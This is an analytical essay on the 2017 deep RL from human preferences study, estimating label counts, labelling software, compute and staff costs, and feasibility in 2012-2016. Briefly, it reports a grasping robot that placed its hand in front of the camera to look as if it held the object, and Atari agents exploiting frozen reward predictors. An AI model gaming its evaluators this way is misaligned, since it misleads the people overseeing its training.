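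In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) express the same idea in terms of information. They take the uncertainty of the averaged prediction, in bits, and subtract the average uncertainty of the individual predictions. The result can't exceed one bit, the most that an answer to a two-way choice can supply. It is $1 - 0.65 = 0.35$ bits for the pair with predictions of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and $1 - 1 = 0$ bits for the other pair.

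According to Zhou and Biyik, disagreement among several networks remains the most common way to choose comparisons by uncertainty. Its benefit in 2017 is doubtful, since random picks did better on some tasks, and Christiano and colleagues call it a crude approximation. Three networks are a small sample for judging uncertainty, and the pairs they disagree about may be strange ones that matter little for the task. Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) also got only a modest gain from choosing pairs by uncertainty in *LEMUR*, a method for learning from several people with conflicting aims, and found that clip length mattered more. An earlier lab that picked its clips at random would probably have needed about as many labels.

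### Human labels against synthetic ones

Comparing human labels with synthetic ones shows how much human mistakes and inconsistency reduce the usefulness of labels. On the robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, so at the low end 700 human comparisons were about as useful as 350 synthetic ones. In Atari, human labels often did about as well as 40% fewer synthetic ones, which makes 5,500 human comparisons about as useful as 3,300 synthetic ones.

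Christiano and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap in Atari. People make errors, and different contractors working on the same run may apply different standards. Uneven working hours can also concentrate the labels on a narrow part of the agent's behaviour. A similar problem made one robot, Hopper, improve irregularly when a contractor departed from the usual schedule. In Qbert, short clips may have been confusing to watch.

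On the Ant task, the robot learned significantly better from people than from synthetic labels, apparently because the contractors had instructions to prefer a robot that was standing upright. The programmed reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less.

Later studies also find a fairly small gap, on average, between human and synthetic labels. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an average score of 75.5 with human labels and 78.6 with synthetic ones on a set of robot tasks. The gap was larger on one walking task, where the score fell from 108 to 91. Kharyal and colleagues asked eight people to rate single clips, and agents trained on those ratings did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ones.

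A label that disagrees with the true reward is not always a mistake, because a movement can score well and still look clumsy. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers labelled clips of robots. For some ambiguous pairs, most of the volunteers preferred the clip with the lower true reward, even though the screen displayed the rewards.

Synthetic labels are close enough to human ones for development work, so a lab with little money can debug the program and tune its settings without paying anyone, then hire people once it works. The 2017 paper's labour bill is small partly for this reason and partly because the team did only one human run per task. Doing as many human runs as synthetic ones, five per robot task and three per Atari game, would have required 143,500 comparisons across the fifteen tasks. That is 120 to 200 hours of work, or about $870 to $1,450 at the minimum wage.

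### How much of the behaviour people saw

Published figures for how much of an agent's behaviour people reviewed in the 2017 work differ by a factor of ten. The abstract on the conference's website gives "about 0.1%", and Leike and colleagues give the same figure in DeepMind's announcement. Christiano and colleagues write "less than 1%" in both the conference paper and the later preprint.

For Atari, the share follows from the published settings. Each of the 5,500 comparisons shows two clips of 25 steps, and a run has 50 million steps:

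$$\frac{5{,}500 \times 2 \times 25}{50{,}000{,}000} = \frac{275{,}000}{50{,}000{,}000} = 0.55\%.$$

This figure is a maximum, because the same footage may appear in more than one comparison. It supports "less than 1%" and is more than five times the 0.1% figure. The 0.1% may come from a mix-up of units, since dividing the 275,000 steps people saw by the run's 200 million game frames gives 0.14%, but nothing in the published versions confirms this.

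The share of the agent's experience shown for human feedback was higher for the backflip. Its 900 comparisons each showed two 1.5-second clips, for a total of 45 minutes of video. That is about 1.1% of the roughly 70 hours of experience that OpenAI reports, slightly above the 1% limit in the paper's abstract.

Christiano and colleagues write that learning a reward cuts human interaction by "roughly 3 orders of magnitude", or a thousandfold. In Atari, the agent takes about 9,100 steps for every comparison, and about 180 steps for every step a person sees. Their estimate lies between these two ratios. The number of comparisons is the better guide to cost, because people are paid for the time they take to answer, however many steps a clip contains.

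### Label counts in 2025 and 2026

Leike and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the number of comparisons would have to fall before the method suited real-world problems. That number has not fallen consistently for simulated robots. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) gives 2,000 pairs as the standard number in benchmarks, nearly three times the 700 used in 2017. Adikari and colleagues use 3,900 synthetic comparisons per simulated teacher by default, although they found 260 enough for adequate behaviour on a Cheetah task.

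Studies with real people tend to use fewer labels. In *LEMUR*, two of the researchers each made 200 comparisons on that Cheetah task, in under 30 minutes per person. In *CLARIFY* (2025), the researchers gave 100 labels per run, on 1.5-second clips. Participants in the study by Kharyal and colleagues gave 100 ratings per task, but they judged recordings of an agent that had already trained on the true reward, a considerable head start over an agent that begins by moving at random.

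Better interfaces have reduced the time per label less than one might expect. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a system that displays many clips at once and lets a person compare whole groups, so one decision yields several preferences. Its developers taught a Cheetah to stand up with 601 preferences in about 35 minutes, and a Walker to do the splits with 616 in 40 minutes. That is 3.5 and 3.9 seconds per preference, including time spent exploring the clips, which is within the range of the 2017 contractors. Only the double backflip, at 2 seconds per preference, was clearly faster.

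The largest reductions in the number of comparisons rely on additional data or models. *OPRIDE* (2026) reports good results on some robot-arm tasks from as few as ten comparisons, but its agents learn from a stored collection of behaviour. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) needs up to 80% fewer answers from its most reliable source of labels. It uses a model trained on images and text to judge most clips and refers only the uncertain ones to that source. A lab working between 2012 and 2016 had no such model, so it should have planned for hundreds of comparisons per robot task and thousands per Atari game, as the 2017 team did.

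## The labelling website and the software around it

Each comparison had to get from the simulator to a person and back while the agent was still training. This took a website, storage for video clips, and code that connected both to the learning program. Christiano and colleagues describe how people used the website but not how it was built. The best guide to that is *rl-teacher*, the open-source version of the system.

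### One comparison from start to finish

Before a person can judge a few seconds of the Hopper robot's movement, the program has to draw the robot frame by frame and save the frames as a short video. No pictures exist until then because the agent controls the robot from a list of joint readings. In Atari, the emulator produces pictures anyway because the agent learns from the screen.

In *rl-teacher*, the program then copies two clips to Google's online storage, and the web page plays them side by side. A picture of the 2017 website in the announcement by Leike and colleagues shows four buttons below the clips: left is better, right is better, tie, and can't tell. Contractors could also use the arrow keys, pressing left or right to choose a clip, up for a tie and down for "can't tell".

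The answer goes into a database as a record of the two clips and the person's choice. The predictor trains on the new record along with the older ones, which slightly changes the agent's rewards.

The robot predictor learns from joint readings and motor commands rather than video, so the program has to store the readings and commands for every clip and match them to the right video. A mix-up would attach people's answers to the wrong behaviour, and the web page would still look normal.

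How the scene is drawn also matters, because people can judge only what they see. OpenAI reports that a robot meant to grasp objects learned to put its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

### A spreadsheet and a chat message

The contractors' instructions suggest a very small operation. Contractors booked slots in a spreadsheet and had one contact for problems. If they ran out of clips for long, they were to "ping @tom on slack", a workplace chat service.

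This was presumably Tom Brown, one of the paper's six authors. According to OpenAI's *Team update*, written when the company had 45 people, Brown had been co-founder and chief technology officer of Grouper, a start-up that arranged for people to meet in person. He had also built early versions of the main server at MoPub, an advertising company. The project therefore had an experienced web engineer, who also seems to have handled the support requests.

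Most of the instructions explain what counts as good behaviour. For Hopper, the robot's centre should move to the right, and its height breaks ties. For Reacher, an arm that is near the target for half the clip and far away for the other half is worse than one that stays at a medium distance throughout.

The Atari instructions also cover clips that begin after the agent has died. Contractors should treat these as average play, but should judge a clip "definitely bad" if it might include even one frame of the death. This helps the predictor penalise the fatal mistake rather than the screens after it.

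Later projects needed a larger organisation. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors. Judging text is also less clear-cut than judging Pong. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues picked the best of four texts themselves and agreed with one another only about 60% of the time. This made it hard to tell a careless labeller from one with different taste. In 2017 most of the questions had a fairly clear answer, and a spreadsheet was enough.

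### The public version

OpenAI released the code in August 2017 with a short announcement, *Gathering human feedback* (2017). The release consists of a reward predictor that works with any agent, an example agent with a choice of three learning algorithms, and the web application. OpenAI says the whole system, excluding the agents, is under 1,000 lines of Python, which would fill about 20 printed pages.

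Getting it to run took more than downloading those pages. A user had to:

- obtain a licence for the MuJoCo physics engine and install it
- set up Python 3.5 and install four packages of the project's code
- create a database, using Django (a toolkit for building websites) and SQLite (a database that fits in a single file)
- open a Google Cloud Storage account and create a publicly readable folder for the clips
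- start the website and the training program separately
- on a server without a monitor, install video tools and XDummy, a program that imitates a screen.

The imitation screen is necessary because the drawing software needs a display and most servers don't have one. Everything can run on a personal computer instead, but according to *rl-teacher*'s instructions this is annoying, because the drawing windows keep jumping to the front while the person is trying to label.

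Users following the instructions also test the system in stages. The agent first trains on the true reward, which checks the simulator and the learning algorithm. It then trains on 1,400 synthetic labels, which checks the reward predictor. People provide labels only after both tests succeed, so a failure at that point probably comes from the website or the labels.

Max Harms, a programmer not listed as an author on the paper, wrote substantial parts of the public version, which differs from the system used for the paper. It supports the simulated robots, but Atari requires a separate extension. With a human teacher and no limit on labels, it requests a label every few seconds, whereas the 2017 team requested them less and less often as training went on. It also trains the predictor on the first 175 labels before the robot starts learning, a step the team used only for Atari.

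The instructions are for one person teaching one agent and have no equivalent of the contractors' time slots. The study's own software had to handle Atari games and several contractors, so it was probably longer than 1,000 lines.

### Keeping people and the program in step

The website itself is ordinary. The difficulty lies in connecting it to a learning program that runs much faster than people can answer.

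At 580 steps a second, an Atari agent takes between 1,700 and 2,900 steps and updates its policy 22 to 36 times in the 3 to 5 seconds a person needs to give one answer. Every answer therefore concerns a slightly outdated agent. A few seconds hardly matter in a run that lasts a day, but longer gaps do, and Atari contractors could start up to 30 minutes late. If the program kept running in the meantime, the agent would take about a million steps, or 2% of its training, without any new answers.

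The allowance for the robot tasks was only 10 minutes, perhaps because those runs were shorter. If the backflip took about an hour to train, that was a sixth of the run.

The program also has to control how many clips are waiting to be labelled. A long queue ensures that contractors always have something to do, but the clips are old by the time anyone sees them. Shortening the queue keeps the clips fresher, but it sometimes runs out, which may be why contractors saw the "out of clips" error.

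Rahtz's reproduction uses a very short queue for clips. The agent adds a clip only if the queue is empty, and otherwise discards it and continues. Answers go through a separate queue that never discards anything, and if it is full, the labelling program waits. This makes sense because the agent can easily produce more clips, but each answer takes a person's time.

An Atari agent can't begin to learn until the predictor has trained on the first 500 comparisons, so the program has to wait for people to label them. *rl-teacher* pauses in a similar way: it prints "0/175 comparisons labeled" and waits until somebody answers. Labelling 500 comparisons takes 25 to 42 minutes if a person is ready. The team's rented computer cost just under a dollar an hour, so this wait cost 40 to 70 cents.

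Labels given early in a run stay as accurate as they were, but they cover situations that a better agent rarely encounters. The Atari predictor trains on only the latest 3,000 labels, which keeps the early ones from dominating. The second half of a run supplies about 1,100 of the 5,500 labels (20%), but by the end these make up 37% of the latest 3,000.

Discarding labels was not essential, however. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, kept every label, up to 6,800 per run. They also alternated training and labelling. The agent trained for a fixed number of steps, a person or a program labelled a set of clips, the predictor trained on all the labels, and the cycle repeated. Their agents learned most of the nine games they tried. But the team also switched to a variant of DQN and usually gave the agent recordings of expert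 play, so we can't tell from the scores how much difference alternating made.

Alternating between labelling and training would have been cheap in 2017. Labelling one Atari game takes 4.6 to 7.6 hours, so leaving the computer idle for all of that time would add $4.50 to $7.40 to the cost of the run. Delay is the bigger problem, because training also has to stop on nights and weekends unless someone is available to label. A university that owned its computers could probably have accepted the delay.

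Collecting labels in batches, rather than during training, makes the software much easier to debug. In their work on language, Ziegler and colleagues, who included Christiano, Brown and Amodei, ran labelling, predictor training and agent training together. An error in any one of the three broke the whole run, and to find it they often had to run one part separately, then reconnect everything. They often noticed problems with label quality only after training had finished. They concluded that collecting labels in batches was the better compromise. *ae rlhf*, a later implementation for students and researchers, also does these steps in turn, so that one person can run the whole process.

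### Labels from the start only

A lab could simplify the software further by collecting all the labels first and then training without people. Christiano and colleagues tried this with 700 synthetic labels for each robot task and about 5,000 for each Atari game, and got the poor results already described.

In Atari that is ten times as many labels from the untrained agent as in a normal run, so a shortage of early labels can't explain the failure. Human error can't explain it either, because the labels were synthetic.

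The team's explanation is that the predictor learned only part of the true reward, which fits the long rallies in Pong. An untrained player misses the ball constantly and seldom scores, so its clips probably show many lost points and few won ones. A predictor trained on them would probably learn to penalise a miss, but learn little about whether a winning shot is better than an endless rally. More clips from the same untrained player would mostly repeat the same information.

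Ibarz and colleagues found that even a predictor from a successful run can fail in this way. They froze such predictors and used each to train a new agent from scratch. In three of the nine games (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye), the new agent did much worse than one whose predictor kept learning. The new agent's predicted reward rose while its actual score collapsed, because it had found behaviour that the predictor overrated. When labelling continues, people see such behaviour soon after it becomes common and can mark it as bad. The researchers found lasting exploitation of this kind only with frozen predictors.

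When Ziegler and colleagues trained a language model to continue a story in a cheerful or descriptive style, labels on the original model's outputs worked as well as labels collected throughout training. The model could already write, so its first attempts resembled its final ones. An Atari agent starts by pressing buttons at random, so its early play is a poor guide to its later play. A lab working on games or robots before 2017 would therefore have needed several rounds of labels, but not a live connection between the labellers and the training run.

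### What a web programmer could have built in 2012

Much of the 2017 system was ready-made. Christiano and colleagues built it on TensorFlow, Google's software for defining and training neural networks, and OpenAI Gym, which lets one program control both Atari games and simulated robots through the same commands. Both tools were less than two years old. The simulators came from other groups, and A2C and TRPO were published algorithms, though the paper doesn't identify whose implementations the team used.

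The team itself developed the reward predictor, the method for choosing pairs of clips, the website and the connections between the three processes. It also had to modify the tasks, for example by hiding the Atari scores.

The web components in *rl-teacher* all had equivalents in 2012:

| Job | Software in *rl-teacher* | Option in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Building the website | Django | Django, public since 2005 |
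| Storing answers | SQLite | SQLite, public since 2000 |
| Storing clips | Google Cloud Storage | Amazon's storage service, open since 2006, or the lab's own disk |
| Making video files | ffmpeg | ffmpeg, which dates from 2000 |
| Drawing without a screen | XDummy | Xvfb, an older program with the same purpose |

An ordinary laptop could have stored the data even in 2012. An Atari picture has 160 × 210 pixels, and one byte is enough for the colour of each. A clip of 25 pictures therefore takes 0.84 megabytes uncompressed, and the 11,000 clips in a full run take about 9 gigabytes. The website would have had to serve one new pair of clips every few seconds.

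Researchers had already built similar websites. Christiano and colleagues cite Picbreeder, a 2008 website where visitors evolved pictures together by choosing the ones they liked. A competent student could probably have built the labelling site in a few weeks.

A lab could even have skipped the website. Rahtz displayed the clips in a window on his own computer and typed L, R or E (for "equal") to answer. He collected 500 comparisons in about an hour, or one every 7 seconds. He was slower than the contractors, but this was good enough to teach an agent to keep level with the other cars in Enduro. A website is useful when the labellers work elsewhere or several of them label clips for the same run.

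Connecting people to a training run was harder. *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, by Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, says that the cost and complexity of studies with real people still lead many researchers to use synthetic feedback. But a lab in 2012 could have avoided most of the timing problems by alternating between rounds of labelling and training. It would then have needed a web programmer for a few weeks and, for much longer, someone who understood reinforcement learning.

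## The bill for the whole study, checked against a reproduction

One Atari run with human labels cost about $61, of which $25 paid for computing and $36 for labour. But people supplied the labels in only 18 of the published study's roughly 600 runs, so most of the computing went into runs without human labels.

### Counting the runs

Each curve in the paper's figures shows how well an agent did during training. Christiano and colleagues averaged five runs per curve on the robot tasks and three on Atari, but ran each task only once with human labels.

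For each robot task, they trained agents on the true reward, on three different amounts of synthetic labels (350, 700 and 1,400) and on human labels. That makes 5 + 15 + 1 = 21 runs per task, or 168 for the eight tasks. They also tried six ablations:

- picking pairs of clips at random
- training one reward predictor instead of three
- collecting all the labels at the start
- removing a penalty on large numbers in the predictor, which discourages it from memorising the labels
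- comparing single frames instead of clips (robots only)
- training the predictor on each clip's true total reward instead of on comparisons.

Six ablations on eight tasks, with five runs each, add 240 runs. On Atari, five ablations on seven games with three runs each would add 105, but Christiano and colleagues mention in an appendix that one BeamRider curve averages only two runs. The table also includes the three behaviours with no score, assuming each took one run.

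| Runs | Atari, 7 games | Robots, 8 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 21 | 40 |
| Synthetic labels, three amounts | 63 | 120 |
| Human labels | 7 | 8 |
| Ablations | 104 | 240 |
| Behaviours with no score | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 196 | 410 |

The least certain entry is the 63 Atari runs with synthetic labels. Christiano and colleagues write that these agents learned from 350, 700 or 1,400 labels, the same amounts as for the robots. That must be a slip, because the Atari procedure collects 500 comparisons before the agent starts to learn. A few lines later they report results with 3,300 synthetic labels, and they compare human labels with an equal number of synthetic ones, which means 5,500. They also mention that Breakout improved "with enough labels", so there may have been a third, larger amount. If there were only two amounts, the Atari total would fall by 21 runs to 175.

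Ablations make up 344 of the 606 runs. Repetition accounts for even more, since running every experiment once would have taken 161 runs.

### What the published runs cost

All but one of the 196 Atari runs were probably full-length. The exception, which trained the Enduro car to keep level with traffic, took less than two hours. At $25 each, the other 195 runs cost about $4,900. This is slightly too high, because 21 of them used the game's own reward and had no predictors to train. If those took 11 hours each instead of a day, the total falls by about $270.

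Machine time is a bigger obstacle than money. One rented computer would need 195 days, or six and a half months, to finish the Atari runs, in which the agents played the equivalent of 21 years at the console's normal speed. Google began renting K80s to the public only about four months before the paper came out, so if the team did all these runs on machines rented in that period, it needed at least two running at once. A university lab that owned four similar computers could have done the same runs in seven weeks if nobody else was using them.

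The robot runs are harder to price because each took between an hour and a day. They barely need a GPU, and a rented computer without one would have cost about $6.50 a day, so the 410 robot runs would have cost between $110 and $2,700. That brings the computing for the whole paper to between $5,000 and $7,600.

A lab that only wanted to know whether the method worked could have run a much smaller study. Suppose it had chosen three Atari games and done three runs of each with the true reward, three with synthetic labels and one with human labels. Those 21 runs would have cost $525 in computing and $108 in labour, assuming everything worked the first time.

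### Computing compared with labour

The remark by Christiano and colleagues that fewer labels would bring diminishing returns rests on the cost of one run with human labels. If $n$ is the number of labels, such a run costs roughly

$$\$25 + \$36 \times \frac{n}{5{,}000}.$$

A method that needed half as many labels would lower the cost from $61 to $43, a saving of 30%. A method that needed no labels would still cost $25 for computing, so better use of labels could save at most 59%. Before this work, when people had to judge far more of an agent's behaviour, halving the number of labels would have nearly halved the cost. The conference version by Christiano and colleagues leaves out both the remark and the footnote with the prices.

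Across the whole study, computing cost at least ten times as much as labour, since the human comparisons came to only $280 to $470 at the minimum wage. Labour cost so little because 147 of the Atari runs used synthetic labels, meaning that a program answered the comparisons instead of people. At five hours per run, people would have needed about 735 hours, or 18 working weeks, and would have earned about $5,300. Labour would then have cost slightly more than computing, much as it did in a single run.

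The team seems to have lacked time more than money. According to the figure captions, an author labelled Reacher and Cheetah because of "time constraints". Contractors would have charged $4 to $7 per task for the same work.

### Runs that never appeared in the paper

Every study of this kind also includes runs that fail and runs that researchers use only to choose settings. Christiano and colleagues don't say how many of these runs they did, so any figure is a guess.

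Reusing existing settings for the learning algorithms kept the study's cost down, and the team could also stop unpromising runs early. Amodei says in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017), an 80,000 Hours interview from shortly after the paper came out, that some of the Atari games take about 10 million steps to learn. A run of that length costs $5, a fifth of the price of a full run.

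On the other hand, the team had a lot to find out. Early experiments led it to use several predictors, check them against labels it had set aside, and allow for random answers. It also tried several clip lengths.

A reasonable guess is that the unpublished runs used between one and five times as much computing as the published ones. That adds $5,000 to $38,000 and brings the computing bill to between $10,000 and $46,000. For $46,000, eleven of the rented computers could run day and night for six months. That is a lot of money for a side project but not for a company lab, and a well-funded university group could have covered it from a grant.

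### Rahtz's eight months

Matthew Rahtz's reproduction is the best independent check on these figures, because he recorded what he used. He did it as a side project in 2017 and 2018. It took eight months, although he had expected three and considered that estimate pessimistic. Other commitments caused much of the delay, but he also underestimated the work.

His *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* lists the computing:

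| Where | Computing time | What he paid |
|---|---|---|
| Google Compute Engine | 150 GPU hours and 7,700 core-hours | $650 |
| FloydHub, a cloud service for machine learning | 292 GPU hours | $200 |
| His university's cluster | 1,500 hours on 4 to 16 cores at a time | Nothing |

A core-hour is one processor core running for an hour. Most of his bill was for processors rather than GPUs. At the $0.85 an hour he quotes for a machine with a K80, the 150 GPU hours on Google's service would have cost about $130 of the $650.

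The $850 total also leaves out the university cluster. Its 1,500 hours amount to 6,000 to 24,000 core-hours, possibly more than he rented from Google. FloydHub charged about $0.50 an hour for eight cores, so the same work would have cost $375 to $1,500 there. At market prices, the whole project used about $1,200 to $2,400 of computing.

Rahtz's 442 GPU hours are less than a tenth of the 4,680 that the published Atari runs would have taken, but he taught his agents only three tasks: moving a dot to the middle of a square, playing Pong, and keeping level with the other cars in Enduro. His spending works out at $400 to $800 per task. At that rate, fifteen tasks would have cost $6,000 to $12,000, close to the estimate for the published runs alone. The agreement is partly luck, because most of his spending went on debugging the program, which a lab has to do only once, and he didn't run the full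 set of comparisons and ablations.

Once the program worked, the runs were cheap. Pong took 13 hours without a GPU, and Enduro took two and a half hours on an 8-core machine with a GPU. Rahtz spent the first hour and a half of the Enduro run preparing the predictor, then made more comparisons while the agent trained for the last hour. He put a time limit on the game so that the weather wouldn't change, because the 2017 team had found that changes in the background confused the agent. At his quoted price for a K80 machine, the Enduro session would have cost about $2. With saved comparisons, the session took half an hour.

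### Where the eight months went

Rahtz took four times as long to get the program working on a supposedly simple task as to write the first version of the code.

The worst fault took a couple of months to find. Neural networks learn poorly when the numbers they receive are on an unsuitable scale, so programs usually normalise them first, for example by subtracting the average and dividing by the typical spread. Rahtz had normalised the pictures for the policy but forgotten to do so for the reward predictor. He also had trouble normalising the predicted rewards.

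The obvious test, whether the predictor could guess which of two clips the judge would prefer, didn't reveal any of this. The predictor was good at guessing, so it appeared to be working. Its guess depends only on which clip has the larger total reward. If every reward were a hundred times too large, two clips with totals of 1 and 0 would have totals of 100 and 0, and the guess would be the same. But the agent's learning algorithm is very sensitive to the size of the rewards, and its settings suit only a narrow range.

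Rahtz found the cause almost by accident. His agent learned much better when he gave the predictor the difference between successive pictures instead of the pictures themselves, and he couldn't see why. Subtracting one picture from the next removes everything that stays still, including the background, which led him to suspect the scale of the pixel values.

A stranger fault involved dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. The predictor has to treat both clips in a pair alike, but Rahtz's program switched off different parts for each clip. When he corrected this, training stopped working, although the predictor's accuracy looked the same as before. For several months he also overlooked a fault in how the program shared work between processors, because its only symptom was a slight loss of speed.

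Such faults take longer to fix when runs are long. A programmer can normally test an idea in seconds, but a ten-hour run allows only about one attempt per night, so a week of wrong guesses yields very little. Running several tests at once costs more and doesn't help much if all the ideas are wrong. Rahtz made faster progress when he started spending up to several days thinking before he launched a run. He also kept a detailed log so that he didn't repeat himself.

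### What he could leave out

Rahtz got his results without several parts of the original method:

- He used one reward predictor instead of three, and chose clips at random.
- He asked for comparisons at a constant rate instead of gradually reducing it.
- He used dropout, but not the adjustable penalty against memorising labels.
- He left out the assumption that people answer at random 10% of the time, because he couldn't see how to include it in a way that would affect training.

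In early tests, his runs were more likely to succeed when he chose clips at random. A university lab could evidently have started with a simpler design, which would have needed less computing and left fewer things to go wrong.

But this evidence covers only three easy tasks. Rahtz used synthetic labels for Pong, where the score changes whenever a player misses the ball. His only published result with human comparisons is the Enduro behaviour, which has no score. He made enough comparisons to cover nearly every position a car can have on the track, so the predictor may largely have memorised them. He didn't attempt the harder games, such as Qbert and Breakout, or any of the robots.

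Rahtz also started with two advantages. He took his A2C program from OpenAI's published code. He advises others against writing their own, because when training fails they can't tell whether the fault is in the learning algorithm or the rest of the system. He also knew that the method worked, so after two months of failed runs he could be sure the fault was in his program. The original researchers would have had to consider that the idea itself might be wrong.

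### One success in three

When Rahtz thought he had finished, he tested the program again on its simplest task, the moving dot, and it failed. He went back to a run that had succeeded and started three more copies with the same settings but different random seeds, and only one of them worked.

A lab that tests a good idea with unreliable settings can easily reject it. If each run has a one-in-three chance of success, the probability that $n$ runs all fail is $(2/3)^n$:

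| Runs | Chance that all of them fail | Cost at $25 a run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | $25 |
| 3 | 30% | $75 |
| 5 | 13% | $125 |
| 8 | 4% | $200 |

If one run in three succeeds, it takes eight runs to have at least a 95% chance of at least one success. Eight runs are still affordable for a single idea, but a research project tests dozens. The true success rate for Rahtz's settings is also very uncertain, since one success in three attempts is compatible with rates from about 1% to 90%.

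Testing one idea on Pong cost him $15 instead of $5 because he ran it with three seeds, which used 480 core-hours in total. OpenAI Scholars, OpenAI's programme for new researchers, offered $25,000 in computing credits, and he thought someone would probably need that much to stop worrying about the cost. That amount would pay for a thousand of the 2017 team's Atari runs, about five times the number in the paper.

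Christiano and colleagues also found that training on a learned reward tends to be less stable than training on the true one, and that results vary more between runs, although the averages are similar. This makes their single runs with human labels hard to interpret. Suppose the scores of individual runs have a standard deviation of $s$. The gap between one human run and the average of three synthetic runs then has a standard deviation of

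$$s\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{3}} \approx 1.15s$$

even if the two kinds of label are equally good. With three human runs per game, it would be about $0.82s$. The 14 extra runs for the seven games would have cost about $850 in computing and labour together. The decision not to do them is another sign that the team was short of time, since $850 is small beside the rest of its computing bill.

### Staff time

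No source records how many months the researchers spent on the work, but some give an idea of how many people were involved. OpenAI's announcement credits Alex Ray, who is not one of the paper's six authors, and nine more people read drafts. In July 2017, Amodei told 80,000 Hours that three or four people at OpenAI were doing technical work on safety, so a large part of that group must have worked on the paper.

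The collaboration was also new. According to Filan (2021), Christiano finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and then went to OpenAI. If the project began after he arrived, it took less than six months. Leike had recently joined DeepMind, and in an interview by Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, he describes the partnership as just beginning. Brown had moved to Google Brain by the time of the conference version.

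These details suggest a short, intense project, though some of the work may have started earlier. A low estimate is the equivalent of two people working full-time for four months, or 8 person-months. A high estimate is all six authors working full-time for half a year, or 36 person-months. The lower half of the range seems more likely, because at least some of the six had other work.

The bill below uses a cost of $10,000 a month per researcher, including overheads, which is probably low for either company. The high figure for human comparisons is double the published total, to allow for pilot runs, waiting and discarded answers.

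| Item | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing, published runs | $5,000 | $7,600 | Run count and rental prices |
| Computing, unpublished runs | $5,000 | $38,000 | Guess |
| Human comparisons | $280 | $940 | Label count and minimum wage |
| Staff | $80,000 | $360,000 | Guess at months and pay |
| Total | about $90,000 | about $410,000 | |

Staff account for nearly nine-tenths of the total at both ends of the range. Graduate students at $5,000 a month would have been cheaper, costing $40,000 to $180,000 for the same 8 to 36 months of work, but that is still several times the computing bill. Less experienced people might also have needed longer.

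In Rahtz's project, too, the labor was worth far more than the computing. He doesn't give his total hours in words, but he mentions having about an hour a day for a side project. An hour a day for eight months is about 240 hours, or six weeks of full-time work. At $10,000 a month, that is worth about $15,000, roughly 18 times what he paid for computing.

The bill is for a project that succeeded, but the researchers could not count on success. In *Jan Leike on OpenAI's massive push to make superintelligence safe* (2023), Leike recalls thinking at the start that they would more likely than not fail to make it work so well in the time they had. He was speaking six years later, and "so well" may set a higher standard than a publishable result. Still, if such projects succeed less than half the time, a funder has to pay for more than two, on average, to get one success. The expected cost of the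 result was then at least $180,000, or about $100,000 with graduate students.

### The same run on current hardware

Computing for a run is now much cheaper, although the exact price depends on how well the software uses the machine. NVIDIA's RTX 5090, a gaming card from 2025, peaks at roughly 100 trillion single-precision operations a second, nearly 40 times the basic peak of one K80 chip. At that rate, it could do the arithmetic for an Atari run in two or three minutes.

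No real program would be that fast, because the games and the network still have to wait for each other. If a program used the same small share of the card's peak speed as in 2017, a run would take about 40 minutes. That estimate is optimistic, because fixed delays don't shrink when the chip gets faster. A cautious estimate starts from the 3.8 hours that Stooke and Abbeel needed in 2018 to train a policy without a reward predictor. By the earlier estimate, the predictors would add 60% to 150% to that time, for a total of 6 to 9.5 hours.

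If a suitable machine rents for an assumed $1 an hour, a run with synthetic labels would therefore cost between $1 and $10. The 195 full-length Atari runs in the paper would together cost between about $200 and $2,000.

Human labels have not become cheaper in the same way. People using a newer interface in 2025 mostly still needed three to four seconds per preference, so 5,000 comparisons take about five hours and cost $36 at the wage the 2017 team assumed. If people label during training, the computer has to stay available for those five hours, so computing costs at least about $5. Labour now costs roughly four to seven times as much as computing in such a run, and halving the number of labels would save about 40% of the total instead of 30%.

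## Which parts a university lab had, year by year from 2012 to 2016

A university could have found people to make the comparisons, and a website to collect them, in any of these years. It also needed simulators, computers, and a learning algorithm that could train a neural network to play Atari games or control a robot. The simulators and computers were available before the algorithms, which appeared between December 2013 and February 2016. How early the experiments could have started therefore depends mostly on the algorithms.

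### What a well-resourced lab could afford

Suppose a well-resourced lab is one that can set aside ten 16-core computers and ten graphics cards for a few months. Assuming each computer costs $5,000, and with cards at $500 to $1,000 each, the equipment costs $55,000 to $60,000. That is about the cost of employing one graduate student for a year at $5,000 a month.

Some university groups had this much equipment or more. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky and two colleagues at the University of Toronto trained an image-recognition network in five to six days on two GTX 580 gaming cards. In 2013, Adam Coates and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, described a cluster of 16 servers with four GTX 680 cards each. Schulman, Levine and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, ran the Atari experiments for *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) on a 16-core computer.

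The table lists one NVIDIA gaming card from each year, with its US launch price and its peak single-precision speed before any automatic boost.

| Year | Card | Launch price | Peak, trillion operations a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | GTX 680 | $499 | 3.1 |
| 2013 | GTX Titan | $999 | 4.5 |
| 2014 | GTX 980 | $549 | 4.6 |
| 2015 | GTX Titan X | $999 | 6.1 |
| 2016 | GTX 1080 | $599 | 8.2 |

From March 2012, a lab could buy a chip for $499 with a slightly higher peak speed at base clock than the 2017 team's K80 chip, which could do 2.8 trillion operations per second. The 2017 runs used less than a tenth of the K80 chip's peak, so a shortage of fast chips can't explain the delay.

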